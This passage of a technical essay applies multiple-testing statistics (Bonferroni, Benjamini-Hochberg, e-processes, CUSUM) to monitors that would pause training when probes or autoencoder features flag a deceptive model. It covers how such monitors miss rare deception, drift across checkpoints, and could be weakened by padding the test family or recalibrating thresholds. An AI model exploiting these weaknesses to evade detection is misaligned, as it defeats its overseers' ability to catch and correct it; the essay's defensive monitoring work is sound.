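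The proof for independent tests considers one signal whose null hypothesis is true and holds all the other p-values fixed. Let r be the number of signals the procedure would keep if this signal's p-value were zero. The procedure keeps this signal exactly when its p-value is at most r × 0.05/m, which happens with probability r × 0.05/m. The list then has r signals, and this one makes up 1/r of it, so on average it adds (r × 0.05/m) × (1/r) = 0.05/m to the share of false alarms. Summing over the m₀ true null hypotheses gives 0.05 × m₀/m, which is at most 5 percent. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) collects brief proofs of this and related results, including one for a version of the procedure that uses e-values, a measure of evidence covered in a later section.

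Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended the guarantee to a type of positive dependence, which roughly means that a higher score on an unaffected signal never makes high scores on the others less likely. Autoencoder features may not meet this condition. Training keeps most of them inactive, so one may activate just when a related one deactivates. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, expects the test result for each feature to depend on all the others in complicated ways.

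Benjamini and Yekutieli also give a correction that works however the tests depend on one another. The developer divides the 5 percent by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m before applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For ten tests the sum is 2.93, so the limits rise in steps of 0.0017. Only the first signal passes. The second fails because its p-value of 0.0053 exceeds its limit of 0.0034, and the later ones fail too.

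| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
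| 0.31 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| **Signals kept** | **1** | **2** | **5** | **1** |

If only one signal is real, the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction is nearly three times as strict as Bonferroni on ten tests, and about 16 times as strict on 4 million. It is a strange choice for a trigger that one signal should be able to set off, because Bonferroni is also valid however the tests depend on each other, and it gives a stronger guarantee.

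### What happens when the model is clean

If every null hypothesis is true, every alarm is false, so V equals R. The false share V/R is then 1 if there is any alarm and 0 if there is none, and its average is

false discovery rate = 1 × P(V ≥ 1) + 0 × P(V = 0) = P(V ≥ 1) = family-wise error rate

The two rates are therefore the same for a completely clean model. If the tests are independent, a developer that runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10 percent will get a false alarm from such a model exactly 10 percent of the time. Dependence between the tests can lower or raise that rate. With ten tests and the worst possible dependence, it could reach 29 percent, although Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that produces this worst case bizarre and rare in practice.

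Most pauses can be false even when a procedure keeps the false discovery rate at 10 percent in every training run. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, of which five are misaligned, and the procedure catches all five. It will also pause about nine or ten of the 95 clean ones, so around two-thirds of the pauses will be false.

### One item from a long list

The two rates differ when some of the signals have really changed. Suppose a model has started writing much more fiction, and 40 of the developer's 50 features respond strongly to fiction. Those 40 now flag more transcripts than before, so their null hypotheses of no increase are false. The other ten features haven't changed, and one of them is labelled "concealing information from developers".

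The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5 percent will list the 40 changed features, which raises its limit for the next p-value to 41 × 0.05/50, or 0.041. Each of the ten unchanged features then has roughly a 4 percent chance of joining the list, so if they are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 34 percent. But the false discovery rate is only 1 percent, because false items are a small part of the list. Bonferroni would keep the chance of any false item to about 1 percent, and Holm to about 5 percent.

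Someone would read through the list for worrying labels. If the concealment feature were there, a decision to pause training would be based on that feature alone, since nobody would pause over features related to fiction. The guarantee applies to the full list and provides little assurance about an item chosen for its label. In this example, every listed feature from the unchanged group would be a false alarm.

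Items near the bottom of the list are particularly doubtful. *The edge of discovery* (2022) describes settings in which the last item on a Benjamini-Hochberg list is false more than 30 percent of the time. This can happen because the false discovery rate is an average over the list, so very strong results at the top can make up for weak ones at the bottom. The paper recommends looking at the local false discovery rate, the probability that an individual result is false.

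Benjamini and Hochberg's own medical example has this weakness. A trial of two heart attack treatments made 15 comparisons of patient outcomes and reported lower mortality with one of the treatments, based on a p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni keeps three of the 15 results, and mortality isn't among them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps four, including mortality, and Benjamini and Hochberg conclude that the mortality claim has adequate support. But mortality has the largest p-value of the four, and it is also the result a doctor would be most likely to pick out and act on.

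### The cost in missed detections

Suppose deception raises a feature's score on a transcript by four standard deviations on average. A deceptive transcript would then pass a 99th-percentile threshold about 95 percent of the time, but would pass the Bonferroni threshold for the run's 4 million readings only about 6 percent of the time.

| Readings covered by the correction | Threshold (standard deviations) | Chance of detection |
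|---|---|---|
| None (99th percentile) | 2.3 | 95% |
| 50: one transcript | 3.1 | 82% |
| 2,000: one feature at one checkpoint | 4.1 | 48% |
| 100,000: one checkpoint | 4.9 | 19% |
| 4 million: whole run | 5.6 | 6% |

To restore 95 percent detection over the whole run, deception would have to raise the score by 7.2 standard deviations.

The loss is less serious if the model deceives often, because one detection is enough to set off the trigger. With 40 deceptive transcripts and independent scores, the chance that at least one passes the strictest threshold is about 91 percent, but a model that rarely deceives would usually go undetected.

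Controlling the false discovery rate instead can recover much of the lost sensitivity when there are many real effects. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, all 32 tests had real effects, which varied in size. Bonferroni detected 42 percent of them, and their procedure detected 65 percent. With four tests, two of which had real effects, the figures were 62 and 70 percent.

For a case closer to the developer's, suppose 100 of the 2,000 transcripts at a checkpoint are deceptive and each raises one feature's score by four standard deviations. Bonferroni at 5 percent would catch about 48 of them, usually with no false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would catch about 88, with about four false alarms. The uncorrected 99th-percentile threshold would catch 95, with 19 false alarms.

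Frane argues for addressing low sensitivity with a larger sample rather than a looser threshold. More transcripts help when the developer tests a feature's average, but they don't make a single deceptive transcript easier to detect. If deception raises the average score by 0.1 standard deviations, the average over 2,000 transcripts would be about 4.5 standard errors above normal, and the average over 8,000 would be about 8.9 above. With a Bonferroni correction for 2,000 such tests, the larger sample raises the chance of detection from about two-thirds to near certainty, provided the developer knows the normal average precisely.

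### Pausing and investigating

Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their procedure for screening, such as testing many chemicals to find candidates for new drugs. Drug researchers want as many good candidates as possible, but too many false ones would overwhelm the next stage of testing. Flagging transcripts for investigators is the same kind of problem, because they check each flag separately and a false one wastes only the time it takes to read a transcript.

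*The edge of discovery* suggests how far down the queue to go. Let ω be the loss from following up a false result divided by the gain from finding a true one. An item is worth following up if its probability of being false is below 1/(1 + ω). If the loss from reading a harmless transcript is a tenth of the gain from finding a deceptive one, investigators should read any transcript with less than a 91 percent chance of being harmless. If the loss from a false pause is nine times the gain from a justified one, the developer should pause only when the chance of a false alarm is below 10 percent. Calculating those probabilities requires an estimate of how common deception is, which nobody has.

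The family-wise error rate is the one to control for the hypothetical commitment, because a single flag from any test automatically pauses training, and further correct alarms don't make a false one less harmful. Benjamini and Hochberg say that this rate matters when a conclusion is likely to be wrong if any of the results behind it is wrong, as when doctors will choose one treatment from several new ones that all seem better than the standard. Goeman likewise argues for the family-wise rate when someone takes one significant result out of context and publicises it.

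The developer can use both kinds of control. It could use a Benjamini-Hochberg list at 10 or 20 percent to choose what investigators read each week, and a much stricter test to decide whether to stop training. It could also test a promising item from the list on new transcripts, without correcting for the search that suggested it.

A looser version of family-wise control, which limits the chance of k or more false alarms, falls between these two. Carlson developed such a method for autoencoder features. It makes no assumption about how the features are correlated, but its guarantee is approximate and applies only for small k. It might suit a team that can easily handle two or three false leads but not fifty.

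A trigger could also depend on a group of signals. Goeman and Solari's *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2012) lets researchers choose any group of results after seeing the data and calculates an upper limit on how many are false. The limits hold for all possible groups at once, so they stay valid even if researchers pick the most impressive group. If the ten signals in the example are independent or positively dependent, one version of the method gives 95 percent confidence that at least three of the four smallest p-values reflect real changes, although Holm's method identifies only two individually. A commitment could require a pause in training when there is 95 percent confidence that at least three signals have really changed. A clean model would trigger this pause at most 5 percent of the time.

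### Objections to correcting at all

Some researchers reject routine correction. The best-known objection comes from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argues that correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis" under which chance is the default explanation for every observation. He thinks this conflicts with empirical science, which assumes that nature follows regular laws. He also argues that reducing false alarms means missing more real effects, and that scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

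Frane replies that correction does not require every null hypothesis to be true. If only two are true, testing each at 5 percent almost doubles the chance of a false alarm. Real effects may be everywhere, but a finite sample still contains misleading patterns, which is why we need statistics. He adds that researchers can still follow up a result that fails a corrected test, since failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't mean accepting it.

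Rothman's argument works well for the investigators' queue, where following a wrong lead does little harm but missing a real problem may be serious. It is much weaker for the trigger, because a model with nothing wrong with it is a realistic possibility, even if the universal null hypothesis may be an odd assumption about biology. Pausing such a model also does the most needless damage.

Perneger's *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that the meaning of a result shouldn't depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. He recommends describing which tests they did and why. *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons* (Savitz and Olshan, 1998) takes a similar view. A developer can publish all its readings uncorrected and let readers judge them. Under the commitment, however, the readings determine a decision without anyone judging them first, so the correction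 has to be part of the rule.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, object that hardly any effect is exactly zero, so the null hypothesis is uninteresting. This objection has some force for a model in training, since almost every feature will change a little between checkpoints, and with enough transcripts even a trivial change will give a tiny p-value. The developer would do better to test whether a feature has changed more than it normally does in training.

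Gelman and colleagues propose estimating all the effects together in a hierarchical model, which assumes that they come from a common distribution. The model pulls each estimate towards the overall average:

adjusted estimate = average + (reading − average) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise in a reading, and τ is how much the true effects vary. Suppose the average change is zero, σ is 1 and one feature has a reading of 4. If the true effects vary widely, with τ = 2, the estimate is 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.9, clearly above zero. If they vary little, with τ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so zero is plausible. The model estimates τ from all the readings, so it pulls an extreme reading closer to the average when the other features have hardly changed.

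Their example is a programme for premature infants at eight sites. Separate tests found an effect at seven sites, the Bonferroni correction at five and the false discovery rate procedure at six. Pulling the eight estimates toward each other makes sense because all the sites ran the same programme. Gelman (2017) still recommends modelling all the comparisons together rather than picking a few and correcting their p-values.

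Deception features are a harder case. If 999 features have not changed and one has risen by 4, the true effects have a τ² of about 0.016. A hierarchical model that assumes normally distributed effects would shrink the one real change to about 0.06. A distribution with heavier tails would shrink it less, but the false-alarm rate would then depend on which distribution the developer chose. Gelman's blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) states that its results assume the prior and the data model are correct. Gelman and colleagues also accept that false discovery rate methods may make particular sense in genetics, where a few real effects lie among a vast number of zeros. Monitoring thousands of features for a rare problem looks more like genetics than like a study of eight sites.

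Researchers have raised other doubts about relying on hierarchical models alone. Ogle et al. (2019) note that these models have no clear procedure for handling multiple tests, although pooling may make one unnecessary. Gelman (*In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, 2014) admits that he now spends a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons. He cites his work on how having many possible analyses to choose from can mislead researchers even when they test only one hypothesis.

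*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) makes a related criticism. Researchers can choose which error rate to control, which tests to include and which correction to apply, often after seeing the data, so the error rate they report is rarely the true one. The paper favors shrinking estimates, as hierarchical models do. Hierarchical models also involve choices, which a developer that wants to avoid a pause could exploit. A developer could still use the shrunken estimates as signals and set the threshold from their highest values in clean data. The false-alarm rate would then not depend on the hierarchical model being correct.

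### What belongs in one family

Critics of correction often ask why a family of tests should stop at one study rather than include every test in a researcher's career. The opposite extreme is to treat each test as its own family. Shaffer (1995), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, says that large social surveys need some error control, but that controlling errors across every possible comparison is impractical.

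Pawitan and Sjölander give an example in which the strength of the evidence seems to depend on how researchers got the data. A study compares a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, is for a measure of how well patients function. After a Bonferroni correction it becomes 0.07, which isn't significant. If another research group works only on that measure and asks for the data, it has run a single test and can call the result significant. But if the first group offered the data because the result looked good, the second group should correct for all ten tests.

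Frane answers that the choice of family is partly subjective but not arbitrary, much like the choice of sample size. A good way to decide is to ask how the results will be used. If success on any one of five independent outcomes would be enough to approve a drug, testing each at 5 percent gives a useless drug about a 23 percent chance of approval, so all five belong in one family. Likewise, the developer's family should contain every test that could pause training by itself, but it can leave out tests that only help explain a pause after it has begun.

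Planning the tests in advance does not remove the need for correction. Many textbooks say it does, but Frane finds no scientific basis for that claim. A developer that names one signal beforehand needs no correction because there is only one test, but a developer that names ten and will pause for any of them has to correct for ten.

The developer also doesn't have to divide the 5 percent equally. It could allow 2.5 percent for its main probe and share the other 2.5 percent among 50 features, at 0.05 percent each. The Bonferroni proof still works because the chances add up to 5 percent.

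A developer that would rather not pause has a reason to make the family too large. With 50 features, a test with the Bonferroni correction detects a four-standard-deviation rise in one of them 82 percent of the time. Adding 950 irrelevant features reduces that to 54 percent. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, adding features can instead make detection easier. Features that are sure to have changed for harmless reasons raise the limit for all the others, as the fiction features did.

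Splitting the tests into several families can raise the overall false discovery rate. Benjamini and Yekutieli observe that controlling the rate in each family also controls it overall, provided the families are large and do not consist only of true null hypotheses. A clean model fails the second condition because all its null hypotheses are true. Combining lists that cover the same signals can also raise the share of false discoveries, as ekernf01 explains in *What FDR control doesn't do*. Suppose the developer tests the same features on two sets of prompts and gets two lists, each with 90 real changes and ten false ones. If the real changes are the same in both lists but the false ones differ, the combined list has 110 features, of which 20, or 18 percent, are false.

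Splitting the tests into separate families also weakens family-wise control. Suppose a developer treats each of its 40 checkpoints as its own family, with fresh transcripts and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each. A clean model then has an 87 percent chance of at least one false pause by the end of training.

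## Testing repeatedly while a model trains

A developer could pool its transcripts as training goes on and rerun one test on everything collected so far, instead of running a separate test at each checkpoint. Successive results then share much of their data, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how fast it rises, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives such figures for a test at the 5 percent level.

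| Looks at the data | False alarm, pooled data | False alarm, fresh data each time | Pocock's level per look | Bonferroni level per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 1.58% | 1% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% | 1.06% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% | 0.75% | 0.25% |

After 1,000 looks at pooled data, the chance of a false alarm is 53 percent, and someone who never stops looking is certain to get one eventually. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the results did not influence when the testing stopped.

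### Thresholds for planned looks

Cancer researchers faced this problem because they could not ethically wait years to find out that one treatment was better. Of 40 trials that Pocock surveyed, 33 had analysed their results before the end, and most had no rule for when to stop. Pocock proposed using the same stricter significance level at every analysis, chosen to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. For ten analyses that level is about 1 percent, twice the Bonferroni level, because each analysis includes the data from earlier ones.

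O'Brien and Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. If z is the test statistic in standard errors and K is the planned number of looks, the two rules stop at look k when

Pocock: z ≥ c

O'Brien and Fleming: z ≥ c × √(K/k)

with a different constant c for each rule. Suppose the developer reviews its pooled transcripts five times during a run of 40 checkpoints. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists the levels for five looks.

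| Review after checkpoint | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% |
| O'Brien and Fleming | 0.0005% | 0.13% | 0.85% | 2.28% | 4.17% |

Doctors often prefer the second rule because it leaves the final test almost as sensitive as it would be without the earlier tests. The rule suits a model in training if deception is unlikely until late in the run. Pocock's rule is better at catching a problem early, before the developer has spent most of its computing budget on a deceptive model.

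Both rules require the developer to fix the number and spacing of the reviews in advance. Lan and DeMets removed that requirement by fixing only how much of the error budget can be used by each stage. A developer might allow itself to use the 5 percent in proportion to the transcripts collected. By checkpoint 8 it could have used 1 percent, on one review or several. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* explains that the reviews then need not be evenly spaced. But the developer still can't schedule an extra review because the last one looked worrying, since the timing would then depend on the results. It also needs to know roughly how long training will last, because no error budget is left if the run continues past its planned end.

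A result that stops a trial early also tends to exaggerate the effect. In a simulation in *Chapter 11*, the true effect was 0.35 standard deviations, but the trials that reached significance estimated it at 0.53 on average. When a test result pauses training, the change in the model is therefore probably smaller than it first looked.

Pooling has a more serious weakness here, because a model may start to deceive late in training, whereas a drug has roughly the same effect throughout a trial. If a feature's average score rises at checkpoint 31, the pooled data at checkpoint 40 include 30 checkpoints from before the change. The test statistic is then half what it would be with the last ten checkpoints alone.

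### Evidence that can be checked at any time

E-values let the developer check the results as often as it likes. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an average of at most one under the null hypothesis. An e-process tracks this evidence as testing continues. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) requires an e-process to have an average of at most one under the null hypothesis when testing stops, whatever rule the tester uses to decide when to stop.

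Suppose that a feature flags 1 percent of transcripts from a clean model, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 3 percent. It starts with evidence of 1 and reads the transcripts one by one. A flag is three times as likely under the second rate, so each flag multiplies the evidence by 3. Each transcript without a flag multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the model is clean, the average multiplier is

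0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

so the evidence has no tendency to grow on average. It is like the money of a gambler who keeps betting everything at fair odds.

Ville's inequality limits the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/α to at most α under the null hypothesis. Suppose the developer stops as soon as the evidence reaches 100. If a clean model had more than a 1 percent chance of reaching 100, those cases alone would bring the average evidence at stopping above one, which contradicts the definition of an e-process. Setting the alarm at 100 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1 percent, even if the developer checks after every transcript and keeps testing indefinitely.

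If the true rate is 3 percent, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132

per transcript. It has to reach ln 100, or 4.6, which takes about 350 transcripts at that rate. (The actual average is somewhat longer because the last flag usually carries the evidence past 100.) After 350 transcripts, the alarm requires 11 flags, when a clean model would have three or four. A test planned for exactly 350 transcripts would need nine, so the freedom to look at any time costs two flags.

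Sharing the 1 percent equally among 50 features raises the alarm level for each one to 5,000. The wait increases only to about 650 transcripts, a third of what the developer collects at one checkpoint, because it depends on the logarithm of the level. The developer can do slightly better by averaging the 50 features' evidence and raising the alarm when the average reaches 100. This is valid however the features are correlated, because the average of several e-processes is also an e-process. One feature on its own would still have to reach 5,000, but if ten rose together, each would need only 500.

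The test works poorly if the developer assumes the wrong alternative. With these multipliers, the evidence grows only if the flag rate exceeds about 1.8 percent. If the rate really rose to 1.5 percent, the evidence would shrink and the test would probably never raise an alarm. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) demonstrates the same problem with a true rate of 55 percent and an assumed rate of 80 percent, and recommends dividing the initial evidence among several alternatives. If the developer put half on a rise to 1.5 percent and half on a rise to 3 percent, it would detect the smaller rise in about 4,800 transcripts. Detecting the larger rise would take at most about 50 more transcripts than with the original test.

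The guarantee also depends on knowing the clean rate. If the true rate were 1.3 percent, as it easily could be with 999 calibration transcripts, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 7 percent. At 2 percent, a clean model would be certain to set off the alarm eventually, typically after about 2,300 transcripts. The developer could allow for this by testing whether the rate is above 2 percent, but would then need about 2,100 transcripts to detect a rate of 3 percent, six times as many as before.

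Other monitoring methods have the same difficulty. *E-valuator* (2025) takes the scores that any verifier model gives to each step of an AI agent's work and turns them into a running test of whether the agent will fail. The test depends on how much more likely a series of scores is when the agent fails than when it succeeds. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that estimating this ratio from calibration data weakens the exact guarantee, so the false-alarm limit holds only with high probability over the choice of calibration data.

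### A test for changed behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use an e-process to compare two versions of a model directly. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ then bets on how the two sets of scores will differ. If b is the old model's score on a prompt and b′ is the new one's, the evidence is multiplied by

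(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The network learns only from earlier prompts, so each bet is fixed before its result is known. It gets better at telling the two models apart as the test goes on, so nobody has to specify the size or type of change in advance. The number ε is a tolerance for small changes. If the models differ by no more than ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never more than e^ε, the multiplier averages at most one.

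The team first set the tolerance to zero and removed the safety training from three open models, saving ten checkpoints of each. They set the alarm level at 20, for a 5 percent error rate, and used up to 2,000 prompts per test. They detected even the least changed checkpoints of Llama 3 almost 80 percent of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent throughout 4,000 prompts, though they ran this comparison only 24 times per model.

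A tolerance of zero would be useless for a model in training because its behaviour is supposed to change. Richter and colleagues therefore tried choosing the tolerance, ε, by measuring a change they considered harmless. In one experiment, they based it on how much different sampling settings changed Llama 3's toxicity. At that tolerance, the test detected all five versions of the model they had trained on unrelated tasks. In another, they based it on how much adding examples to the prompt changed Llama 3's translations. The test still distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

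A developer could use the same approach with a trusted earlier checkpoint as the old model and base the tolerance on how much behaviour normally changes between checkpoints. But Richter and colleagues say the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only after a rare trigger. They also note that measuring deception is still an open problem. The developer could use a probe's score instead of a rating of the answers, but the test would then respond to changes in the probe's accuracy as well as the model's honesty.

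Other researchers have used anytime-valid methods to interpret models. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) tests claims about circuits, and *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) tests individual features. The section on experiments with real features returns to this work.

### Changes that begin late

An e-process that starts at the beginning of training is slow to detect a late change because the evidence shrinks while the model is clean. In the example, its logarithm falls to about −184 after ten clean checkpoints of 2,000 transcripts each. If the flag rate then rises to 3 percent, it takes over 14,000 more transcripts, or seven more checkpoints, for the evidence to reach 100.

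CUSUM, a method that Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the evidence fall below 1:

new evidence = max(1, old evidence × multiplier)

A change is then almost as easy to detect at checkpoint 30 as at checkpoint 1. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a learned version of this method to text as a model writes it, to find where the model starts making things up. In the cases it detected, the method raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a detector that evaluated each token separately at the same false-alarm rate.

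CUSUM gives a weaker guarantee than the e-process. Each time the evidence returns to 1, it can start climbing toward the alarm level again, so a clean model will eventually set off a false alarm. CUSUM guarantees only that the average number of transcripts before this happens is at least the alarm level. At a level of 100, that could mean a false alarm every 100 transcripts, or 20 false alarms per checkpoint for each feature. At the same level, the e-process had a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

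The average time between false alarms is a useful measure for a factory that can stop a machine, inspect it and restart it, but it is harder to use for a guarantee about a single training run. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) proposes limiting the chance of a false alarm in any window of a given length, such as 30 days. A developer could choose a window as long as the training run. According to a simple bound, setting the CUSUM level at 400 million keeps the chance of a false alarm across 80,000 transcripts and 50 features to at most 1 percent. Detecting a rise to 3 percent would then take about 1,500 transcripts.

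The developer can do better than this because it tests saved checkpoints, which don't change while it reads their transcripts. It therefore needs to start a new e-process only at each of the 40 checkpoints, not at each of the 80,000 transcripts. It can leave the earlier e-processes running to detect smaller changes that last for several checkpoints.

| What the 1 percent covers | Alarm level | Transcripts to detect a rise to 3% |
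|---|---|---|
| One feature, one start | 100 | 350 |
| 50 features, one start | 5,000 | 650 |
| 50 features, a start at each of 40 checkpoints | 200,000 | 930 |

Even the strictest of these would usually raise an alarm at the first checkpoint after such a change. It can still miss rare deception, as can any method that counts flags.

### The clean rate changes during training

All these methods assume that a clean model's flag rate stays at or below 1 percent. But each checkpoint is a different model, and training can change the distribution of a probe's scores even if it doesn't make the model less honest.

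Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much a probe's false-alarm rate can change when the model is updated. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a later version while keeping the probe and threshold the same. In one group of nine comparisons, mostly between a base model and its instruction-trained version, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. At that rate, the developer's e-process for one feature would reach 100 after about 30 transcripts from an innocent model.

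A developer that checked only how well the probe ranked prompts would have seen almost no change. The probe's chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same, but many more scores pass the threshold.

The false-alarm rate can also fall. In a second group of nine, moving from one release of Mistral's instruction-trained model to the next cut the false-alarm rate to about a twentieth, but detection of harmful prompts also fell, from 74 to 37 percent. The smallest updates in the study were successive stages of post-training, which are the closest to the steps between a developer's checkpoints. Four of these updates changed the false-alarm rate by between −22 and +6 percent. Changes of that size between neighbouring checkpoints might be manageable, but they could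 add up over 40 checkpoints.

The obvious remedy is to reset the threshold at each checkpoint. When Shire and Kim did this using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate in the first group returned to within 4 percent of its target. This is easy for a probe that detects harmful prompts, because a prompt remains harmless whichever model processes it, but a deception probe monitors the model's own behavior. If the developer resets the threshold to flag 1 percent of the new model's transcripts, the probe will flag 1 percent of them however deceptive the model has become.

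Even a little contamination can make a threshold miss most harmful prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 1 percent of their stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold caught no more than 1.7 percent of harmful prompts. A developer therefore needs calibration transcripts from tasks in which the model has little to gain from deception, or in which someone can check that it was honest. The developer should then look for deception in other tasks. The clean flag rate may differ between the two kinds of task, so the developer would have to measure the difference on a model it trusts.

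Probes can also stop working as training continues. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model during training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. A linear map between the old and new activations, plus a constant, restored them without new labels. But restoring a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily restore its false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tried two such maps in 27 cases. One left the rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27, and the other did so in 13.

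Some probes last much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's benchmark results, and a probe trained at step 400,000 still worked about as well as the others at step 2,627,000. A developer can't assume either outcome for a deception probe without testing it.

Retraining the probe at every checkpoint keeps it up to date. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning, while a retrained one fell only to 0.792. But each retrained probe is a new test that needs its own threshold, and any choice of layer or training data gives developers another chance to pick a result they prefer. If the labelled examples come from the current model, someone also has to know which are deceptive.

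Autoencoder features are even harder to follow, because separate autoencoders trained on two checkpoints number their features differently and learn partly different ones. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) pairs features whose activity is similar on the same texts and treats a feature as lost if its best match is too weak. A commitment that names "feature 4,112" could therefore lose its signal between checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary of features to all the checkpoints at once, but the developer would have to wait for all the checkpoints, which is too late for deciding whether to pause.

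### A monitor tested during training

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for emergent misalignment on actual training runs. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Before training, they found seven directions in the model's activations, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A regression fitted on other training runs used those seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised a flag if the predicted rate was above 6 percent.

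The monitor missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones, over 468 checkpoints from 36 new runs. If false alarms were independent, a 2 percent rate would give a run of 13 safe checkpoints a 23 percent chance of at least one. But all five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, and none occurred in the 12 runs that stayed safe.

This is encouraging, but 12 runs without a false alarm are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 22 percent per run. All 12 also used the same dataset, which barely changed the models' activations. A second experiment was a harder test because it trained models on safe and dangerous answers to the same questions, and even the safe training changed some models considerably. In that experiment, the monitor flagged 0.9 percent of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 percent of dangerous ones.

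Reading activations gave little advance warning. In four of 24 dangerous runs, the flag came before the model's behaviour crossed the threshold. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. But reading activations takes much less compute than testing behaviour at every checkpoint.

The calibration was also specific to one kind of training. Nghiem and colleagues had fitted the monitor on runs that updated only a small set of added weights. When training updated all the weights, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well but missed about 22 percent of the dangerous ones. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibrating it didn't help. The developer plans to use an early checkpoint as its standard of normal behaviour, but a model that was deceptive from the beginning might show no change from that standard.

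### Waiting for a signal to persist

A developer might decide to pause only if a signal passes its threshold at two consecutive checkpoints. If each checkpoint is tested on fresh transcripts, a clean model would rarely pass the threshold twice in a row. The run has 39 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, so the developer could test each checkpoint at 3.6 percent and keep the chance of any false pause to about 5 percent (39 × 0.036² ≈ 0.05). Bonferroni would allow only 0.125 percent per checkpoint. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) develops this idea for online experiments. It proves that no constant threshold can work if testing has no end, though the threshold can come arbitrarily close to constant.

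The calculation fails if the developer reuses the same prompts at each checkpoint, because a false alarm at one checkpoint then tends to recur at the next. If a false alarm at the first checkpoint always repeated at the second, the chance of false alarms at both would be 3.6 percent instead of 0.13 percent.

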